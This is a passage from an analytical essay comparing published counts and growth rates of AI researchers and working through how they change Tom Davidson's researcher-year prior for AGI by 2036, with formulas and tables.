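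Growth may also have been faster in some periods than 11.4%, a rate that comes from an older set of Scopus data. In the revised set used by *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), peer-reviewed AI papers grew nearly 12-fold between 2000 and 2019, or about 14% a year. The revision raised the accuracy of the data from 80% to 84%, so the new rate is probably better, but a fair amount of error remains. If 14% held for the field's whole history, a field of ten people would have grown to about 43,000 by 2020.

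The Scopus data do not support extending 14% annual growth back to 1956, however. With growth of 11.4% a year before 2000 and the revised rate afterwards, the projection reaches about 13,900 people in 2019, just over half of the 25,400 that Element AI's count implies for that year. Sinick's data on the earlier decades more than close the gap. If the field doubled every five years until 1995, grew by half between 1995 and 2000, and then grew 12-fold, ten people in 1956 would have become about 40,000 by 2019. This calculation applies Sinick's early rate to the nine years before his data begin, and it combines two databases that cover different papers.

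The third explanation is that teams got larger, so the number of people grew faster than the number of papers. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers 496,577 AI papers from 1990 to 2021. The average number of authors per paper rose from 2.1 to 4.2, or 2.3% a year, and the share with a single author fell from 31% to 3%. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) reports a rise from 2.8 to 3.3 authors per paper between 2008 and 2017 in a smaller collection.

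Adding 2.3% a year to Davidson's rate turns ten people into about 32,000 by 2018. Larger teams could not explain much more than this, because running the trend in authors per paper backwards from 1990 gives an average of about one in 1956, the minimum possible.

Larger teams don't add proportionally more people to the field, because each researcher now appears on more papers. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses a collection in which papers rose about 176-fold between 2000 and 2019, from 91 to over 16,000, while authors per paper rose from about two to about four. If each author had appeared on the same number of papers throughout, the number of authors would have risen about 350-fold. It rose 278-fold, from 194 to nearly 54,000, which was still faster than the number of papers by about 2.5 percentage points a year on a continuous basis. The collection's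 growth rates of over 30% a year are a poor guide to AI as a whole, because its 91 papers in 2000 were far fewer than the field published. The comparison between authors and papers is more useful, provided that the selection of papers didn't change in a way that favoured large teams.

Paper counts also miss people who don't publish. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* (2020) found that the number of researchers with machine learning skills at five companies rose 27% in the year to June 2020, while the industry's AI publications were not increasing. The researcher count relies on LinkedIn profiles, so some of the rise could come from existing researchers who added "machine learning" to their skills.

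Any one of the three explanations is enough to reach Element AI's count. Together they exceed it by a wide margin, but this matters less because Element AI counted only authors at 21 conferences in one year, which leaves out many working researchers. A combination comes much closer to Tencent's count of 200,000 than any single explanation does. Starting with 50 people and using the period growth rates gives about 154,000 researchers in 2017. However, the near match would be a coincidence, because those 154,000 would be people who write papers, while Tencent's count includes the accountants and salespeople of AI start-ups.

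A projection from 1956 with defensible inputs can give anything from 8,000 to more than 150,000 researchers by 2017 or 2018, so it can't show which headcount is right.

### Which disagreements are real

Element AI and Tencent counted different groups of AI researchers, so both counts could be correct. Much of the gap between niplav's published mean and the Element AI total comes from using different dates and from comparing a mean with a single-value calculation. Once both differences are removed, the simulation's midpoint path is within about a third of every version of the Element AI total.

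At least part of the difference between the growth estimates for the last decade is a real disagreement. The OECD's 3% and the revised AI Index's 14% both describe AI publications over overlapping years, so they can't both be good guides to the field's growth. The difference between 14% for papers and 21% for conference attendance is easier to reconcile, since the number of attendees can grow faster than the number of authors.

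Another real disagreement is whether the number of researchers stagnated during the AI winters. niplav assumed that it nearly did, but Sinick's paper counts and SIGART's membership grew quickly. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* shows the yearly number of computer science authors starting to rise faster in the late 1980s, when niplav's second winter begins. This is only weak evidence against stagnation, because the series covers all of computer science, of which AI was a small part, and because steady percentage growth also looks like a late acceleration on a chart of absolute numbers.

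Whether to start with ten or 50 researchers in 1956 is mostly a question of definition.

*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), the report of a workshop where Element AI presented its survey, recommends that researchers combine several data sources to build better proxies. That is good advice for sources that cover the same people. Several pairs of estimates do not, and no arithmetic on the published figures makes them comparable:

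- AI Impacts' 32,150 conference visits and Element AI's 22,400 authors, both for 2018. They look similar, but one counts visits and the other counts people.
- Sinick's 260,000 authors and any yearly headcount, because his figure covers people from different decades.
- Tencent's 200,000 people in 2017 and Rathinam and Kinoshita's 519,000 in 2026. One figure is for the world and the other for the United States, and the definitions differ too, so the change between them isn't a growth rate.
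- Epoch AI's author series and any total, because the series give growth rates but no headcount for the field.
- Bloom and colleagues' effective researchers and any headcount, because the first also rises with spending on computers.

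## What the differences change in Davidson's AGI forecast

Estimates of worldwide researcher-years to the end of 2019 run from 83,000 to 2.5 million, a factor of 30. Such differences barely change Davidson's AGI forecast. His rule based on researcher-years gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and multiplying the total by ten lowers that to about 7%. The growth rate, the start date and a judgment about how hard AGI looked in 1956 all matter more.

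Writing in 2021, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much time, labour and computing power have gone into AI research, and whether AGI exists yet. He asks what probability that person should give to AGI being developed by 2036. He divides AI research into trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and counts every trial so far as a failure. He uses three definitions of a trial: a calendar year, a 1% increase in total researcher-years, and a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system.

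### From failures to a probability

Davidson's method starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the share of successes as the chance that the next trial succeeds. By 2020, AI research had gone 64 calendar years without producing AGI, so the chance of AGI would be 1/66 in the following year and about 20% within 16 years.

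Davidson considers this far too high. The same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, and ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. He therefore keeps the one imaginary success but uses 299 imaginary failures. This sets the first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of research produces AGI, at 1/300. After 64 real failures, the chance for the next year is 1/364. The chance that the next 16 years all fail is

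363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of AGI by 2036 is the remaining 16/379, or 4.2%.

The figure of 1/300 is a judgment. Davidson looked at technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and at inventions that transformed work and society, and asked how often such things succeed. He favours a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. At 1/300, AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in the first 100 years of research and a 50% chance in the first 299.

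Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, which looks like a mix-up with the 4% chance of AGI by 2036 under the calendar-year rule. A first-trial probability of 4% would raise his researcher-year forecast from 8% to about 18%.

### Why a 1% increase counts as one trial

The researcher-year rule rests on the economic model of research that Jones introduced:

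dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the headcount and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating over all past time gives

A^(1 − φ) / (1 − φ) = δ × R

since the integral of the headcount is the cumulative total R. Solving for A gives

**A = c × R^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ)**

where c is another constant. This works only if φ is below 1. Davidson's evidence for that is that the number of researchers rose exponentially through much of the 20th century while technology improved at a roughly steady percentage rate. If φ were 1, the rate of improvement would have risen in proportion to the number of researchers.

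A 1% increase in R multiplies A by 1.01^m, whatever the value of R. Davidson then assumes that every 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He thinks successive 1% improvements involve similar amounts of real progress, and he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the research that AGI requires. Each 1% increase in total researcher-years therefore counts as one trial.

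The number of trials between two dates is therefore

ln(R at the later date / R at the earlier date) / ln(1.01)

and only the ratio of the totals matters. At 11% growth, R rose about 800-fold between 1956 and 2020. A rise from 100 to 80,000 researcher-years contains about 670 trials, and so does a rise from 1,000 to 800,000.

The rule works only if some research took place before 1956, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. In a footnote, Davidson assumes that the field was already growing at a steady rate by then. With ten researchers in 1956 and 11% growth, that implies about 96 earlier researcher-years. This figure comes from the formula, not from historical records of AI research.

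### Growth compared with a typical field

Davidson derives the chance per trial from the calendar-year rule. He reasons that 1/300 a year was a judgment about research fields in general, so it should apply to a field that grows at a typical rate. If the AI field grows faster than that, each calendar year contains more trials and AGI becomes more likely.

His figure for typical growth is 4.3% a year, the average growth in American research effort from 1930 to 2014 according to Bloom and colleagues. For AI he uses 11%, from a range of 3% to 21% in the sources he reviewed. It is easiest to count in steps of 4.3%, each of which is one year's growth in a typical field and so has a first-trial probability of 1/300. The number of such steps in one calendar year of AI research is

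k = ln(1 + AI growth) / ln(1 + typical growth) = ln(1.11) / ln(1.043) = 2.48

The 64 years to 2020 then count as 64k failures, or 159, and the 16 years to 2036 add another 16k, or 40. Putting these into the calendar-year calculation gives

**chance of AGI by 2036 = 16k / (299 + 80k)**

With k = 1 this is 4.2%, the same as under the calendar-year rule, and with k = 2.48 it is 8.0%. Counting in steps of 1% also gives 8.0%, with about 670 failures and a first-trial probability of about 1 in 1,270.

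The formula is a compact version of Davidson's calculation and matches his published results to within about 0.1 percentage points. The table shows his results for a first-trial probability of 1/300.

| AI growth per year | Chance by 2036 if typical growth is 4.3% | Chance by 2036 if typical growth is 8.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 11% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| 16% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
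| 21% | 11% | 7.6% |

On the web page, the heading above the results for typical growth of 8.6% wrongly repeats 4.3%. The report's text gives 5.1% for that growth, and the formula reproduces the results only at 5.1%.

The 8.6% comes from the upper end of the growth rates that Bloom and colleagues found for individual fields. Davidson concedes there is a case for a figure above 4.3%. Growth in American research as a whole mostly reflects the largest fields, and smaller fields may grow faster. AI was a small field for most of its history, so 4.3% may be too low for it.

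The two growth rates also measure different things. The 4.3% is growth in research spending divided by a wage, while the 11% is growth in papers, so neither counts people. Sinick cites one of the few available growth rates for people, 3.3% a year for science and engineering researchers in OECD countries. Using that rate for typical growth instead of 4.3% would raise the forecast to 9.2%. The 3.3% rate covers only 1995 to 2005, so it is not clearly better than 4.3%, but the choice of measure can change the forecast by more than a percentage point.

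Faster growth raises the forecast by less and less further down the table. The formula applies the same growth rate before and after 2020, so a higher rate adds past failures as well as future chances to succeed. However high the rate, the forecast can't exceed 16/80, or 20%, which is close to the result from Laplace's original rule.

### What a larger total does

A larger total matters only if the field reached it from the same starting point, because multiplying every headcount by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. A further tenfold increase in R adds

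ln(10) / ln(1.043) ≈ 55 failed trials

to the 159 that AI research already had. If the total keeps growing at 11% a year after 2020, the forecast becomes 39.7 / (497 + 55), or 7.2%. A total a thousand times as large would still leave it at 6.0%.

The effect is small because Davidson's starting judgment already includes 299 imaginary failures. With no real failures, the same 16 years of growth would give a chance of 11.7%, so all the unsuccessful research from 1956 to 2020 lowers the forecast by less than four percentage points. The total matters more if the starting judgment is more optimistic. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, a tenfold larger total lowers the forecast from 13.3% to 11.3%.

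The amount of work before the 1956 Dartmouth workshop matters as much as the total, because the formula uses the ratio between them. If that early work came to about 10 researcher-years instead of 96, the forecast would also fall to about 7.2%. It is hard to say which number is more accurate, because that depends on whether early work on logic, statistics and electronic brains counts as AI.

The estimates also differ in how fast the field grew, so multiplying one total by ten isn't a complete test. The next table applies the rule to each estimate's own history. Every case uses headcount growth of 11% a year after 2020 and, before 1956, steady growth at the estimate's own early rate.

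| History up to 2020 | Total to the end of 2019 | Total in years of work at the 2019 headcount | Failed trials | Trials from 2020 to 2036 | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's preferred rate, from ten people | 83,000 | 9.2 | 164 | 40 | 8.0% |
| Element AI, steady growth | 204,000 | 8.0 | 188 | 43 | 8.1% |
| Element AI, growth by period | 267,000 | 10.8 | 199 | 38 | 7.0% |
| niplav, midpoint path with the code corrected | 236,000 | 5.8 | 149 | 51 | 10.2% |
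| Tencent, industry | 1.70 million | 6.1 | 247 | 49 | 8.2% |

Tencent's total is more than eight times the steady-growth total from Element AI, yet the forecasts differ by only 0.1 percentage points. The faster growth implied by Tencent's larger headcount has two effects that almost cancel. It adds failures, but it also makes each new year of work increase the total by a larger percentage.

The forecast depends much more on when the researchers worked than on how many there were. The largest gap in the table is between two histories with similar totals. In niplav's simulation the field boomed late, so the total in 2019 equals less than six years of work at that year's headcount. Combining Element AI's count with growth by period gives a field that was already large in the 1990s, so the total equals nearly 11 years of work at the 2019 headcount.

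### Uneven growth and the start date

In a footnote, Davidson compares a field that grows at 16% throughout with one that grows at 11% until 2020 and at 16% afterwards. Slower growth before 2020 means fewer failures, which raises the forecast. But it also makes the cumulative total larger relative to the headcount, so the total's growth rate rises only gradually from 11% towards 16%. Fewer trials then take place by 2036, which lowers the forecast. He concludes that the difference is usually small and can raise or lower the forecast.

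Calculations with the formula support his claim. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the slower past raises the forecast from 14.8% to 16.0%. With 1/300, the forecast is 9.7% with either history. If growth after 2020 is 11% and past growth was only 7%, the forecast falls from 8.0% to 7.3%.

Growth after 2020 has a larger effect. If the field grew at 11% a year until 2020 and then slowed to 3%, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 5.6%. If growth instead sped up to 21%, the chance would be 11.4%. A better historical total can't narrow that range, because the range depends on growth after the period the total covers.

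The start date also matters more than the total. Davidson tries a start in 2000 as well, because someone who thinks AGI could not have been built without brain-scale computing power has no reason to count earlier failures. This raises his central researcher-year forecast from 8% to 10%. His high-end forecast, which combines a first-trial probability of 1/100 with growth of 16%, rises from 15% to 25%.

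At 11% growth, starting the count in 2000 removes about 12% of the researcher-years up to 2020 but 69% of the failed trials. The 1960s added very little to the total but contain as many 1% increases as the 2010s. An error in the early history can therefore matter for the forecast even if it hardly affects R.

Davidson leaves his central estimate at 8% because another reasonable change has the opposite effect. Using half an imaginary success instead of one, with the first-trial probability unchanged, makes each failure count for more and lowers the forecast to 5.8%. He gives the two changes roughly equal weight.

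### Definitions that make headcounts matter

Davidson also tried two other ways of turning researcher-years into trials and rejected both. In the first, each researcher-year is a trial. In the second, a trial is a 1% increase in the number of researchers, counting up from one researcher each year. A year with 10,000 researchers then contains ln(10,000) / ln(1.01), or about 930 trials, and a year with 100,000 researchers contains about 1,160.

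The next table shows how much the level of the headcount matters under each definition. The calculation starts with ten people in 1956, grows the headcount by 11% a year, and sets the chance per trial so that every definition gives 8%. It then multiplies every headcount by ten without changing the chance per trial.

| Definition of a trial | Original headcounts | Ten times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
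| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 8% | 8% |
| A 1% increase in researchers within a calendar year | 8% | 9% |
| One researcher-year | 8% | 42% |

Davidson has good reasons to reject the assumption that every researcher-year has the same chance of producing AGI. Under that assumption, the gap between Element AI's count and Tencent's would dominate the forecast. In the economic model, it requires either that φ is exactly 1, for which he finds no evidence, or that every absolute improvement in technology is equally likely to produce AGI. The second option would make each 1% improvement more likely to produce AGI than the last, and he sees no sign that breakthroughs become more frequent in this way.

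The rule also has odd consequences. In a field that grows exponentially, it puts nearly all of the probability within one or two factors of ten in total effort, a range that AI research would cross in a few decades. At 11% annual growth, each year contributes about a tenth of all the research ever done, so the chance of success in the next year settles at about 10% and stays there even after a thousand years of failure.

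Davidson finds the results of the within-year definition plausible. That definition accounts for the fact that doubling the number of people in a year doesn't double progress, but it leaves out how research gets harder from one year to the next. He prefers the cumulative definition because he can derive it from the economic model, and he knows of no simple derivation for the within-year definition.

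Absolute totals could matter even under Davidson's preferred definition if someone chose the first-trial probability differently. Davidson suggests finding out how many researcher-years other ambitious technologies took. If similar projects had typically needed a million, it would matter a great deal whether AI research had used 200,000 or 1.7 million. The comparison would be useful only if the counts for AI and for the other projects defined a researcher in the same way, and even the existing counts of AI researchers use different definitions.

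### Computing power and the combined estimate

The third trial definition, based on computation, gives a central estimate of a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. This estimate is higher mainly because computing power was getting cheaper and developers were spending more on it, so Davidson expected many 1% increases in computation by then.

Growth in the number of researchers affects this rule too. To set the chance per trial, Davidson estimates how many doublings of computation are worth one doubling of total researcher-years. He uses an OpenAI analysis which found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 doublings. At 11% growth, total researcher-years doubled about once in that time, so he gets a ratio of about 5.5 and uses 5. If the number of researchers had grown 21% a year, total researcher-years would have doubled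 1.9 times and the ratio would be only 2.8. Each doubling of computation would then count for more, which would raise the forecast.

With a ratio of 5, this method gives 7% if the most expensive AI system by 2036 uses $100 million of computation, and 13% if it uses $100 billion. Davidson averages these results with others based on rough estimates of the computation in a human childhood and in all of animal evolution, which brings the figure up to 15%.

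For his overall estimate, Davidson initially gives each of the three definitions a weight of 30% and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduces the weight of the versions that had made AGI by 2020 most likely. The result is about 8%, with a low-end estimate of 1% and a high-end estimate of 18%. The researcher-year rule gives the same 8% by coincidence.

The researcher-year rule has less than a third of the weight in the combined estimate, so errors in its inputs affect that estimate less than they affect the rule's own result. A total ten times larger would lower the combined estimate by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. Assuming 21% growth instead of 3% would raise it by at least two percentage points, before counting the effect on the computation rule.

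### Objections to the framework

One objection to the forecast is that research doesn't consist of independent trials with a constant chance of success. Researchers build on earlier work, and nobody could have produced AGI in 1957. Davidson accepts this and tests a version of the model in which AGI needs several independent achievements. He keeps the chance of AGI in the first 100 years the same and moves probability from the early decades to later ones. Under the calendar-year rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with 100.

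That reply works because his model doesn't specify how many of the achievements are still missing. If three independent ones are known to be missing after 64 years of attempts, the chance of AGI by 2036 is only 0.8%, even when he gives each a 50% chance of success in its first year. Davidson leaves this case out of his estimate because it relies on knowledge of the field's current state. That is a fair reason to exclude it from a prior, but anyone who has that knowledge should still use it when forecasting.

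Davidson works out the first-trial probability from what he judges reasonable over 50 or 100 years, so his method doesn't require a direct opinion about a number that can seem meaningless. With ten researchers in 1956, a 1% increase in the total takes about five weeks, and the rule gives those five weeks roughly a 1 in 1,270 chance of producing AGI. Nobody has a well-founded opinion about such a number. Davidson also shows that one can drop the trials and state directly how likely AGI is to need a given amount of research.

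This deals with the arbitrary size of a trial but helps less with the judgment about the first 100 years, which depends on the technologies one compares with AGI. Epoch AI considers the choice of comparisons one of the most important parts of the framework. Across Davidson's preferred range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, the researcher-year forecast runs from 3.3% to 13%, a wider range than any of the rival histories produces.

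Davidson argues that similar reasoning need not give a substantial chance to everything people have long failed to achieve, such as finding the philosopher's stone, because different cases require different inputs. Alchemists started much earlier, and few people still work on their problem. There is also more reason to think the philosopher's stone is impossible than to think AGI is, since the human brain at least shows that general intelligence can exist.

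Giving an initial weight of 20% to the possibility that AGI is impossible lowers the researcher-year forecast from 7.9% to 5.7%. The failure to develop AGI by 2020 raises that weight to 28%, since one would expect such failure if AGI were impossible.

Davidson has a weaker answer to the objection that the forecast depends too little on exactly what researchers are trying to build. Someone applying the method to a chess program in 1956 should have used a higher first-trial probability than for AGI, but the historical comparisons are too loose to show how much higher. They are also unlikely to distinguish AGI from a slightly easier version of it.

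### A prior from 2021

Davidson's 8% estimate doesn't account for what AI systems can do. He wanted a starting point that people could adjust with other evidence, so he excluded the opinions of AI researchers, comparisons between machines and brains, and even the observation that the systems of 2021 were some way from AGI. Only the computation rule departs slightly from this approach.

Davidson expected the limits of existing systems to make AGI less likely in the next few years than his figures suggest. He expected surveys of experts to support higher probabilities over the following decades. He expected the same, to a lesser degree, of a colleague's draft forecast based on the computation needed to train a transformative system.

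Davidson himself calculated that if AGI is also absent by 2025, his combined estimate for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. For the researcher-year rule alone, the formula becomes 11k / (299 + 80k), which gives 5.5%. No AI system had met his definition of AGI by the end of 2025, so his inputs now give the lower figures.

They are no longer a good summary of what people know about AI. The drop to 4.6% comes entirely from five more years without AGI. It would be the same whether AI had made no progress in those years or had come very close to AGI, as long as the number of researchers and the amount of computation grew as Davidson had forecast.
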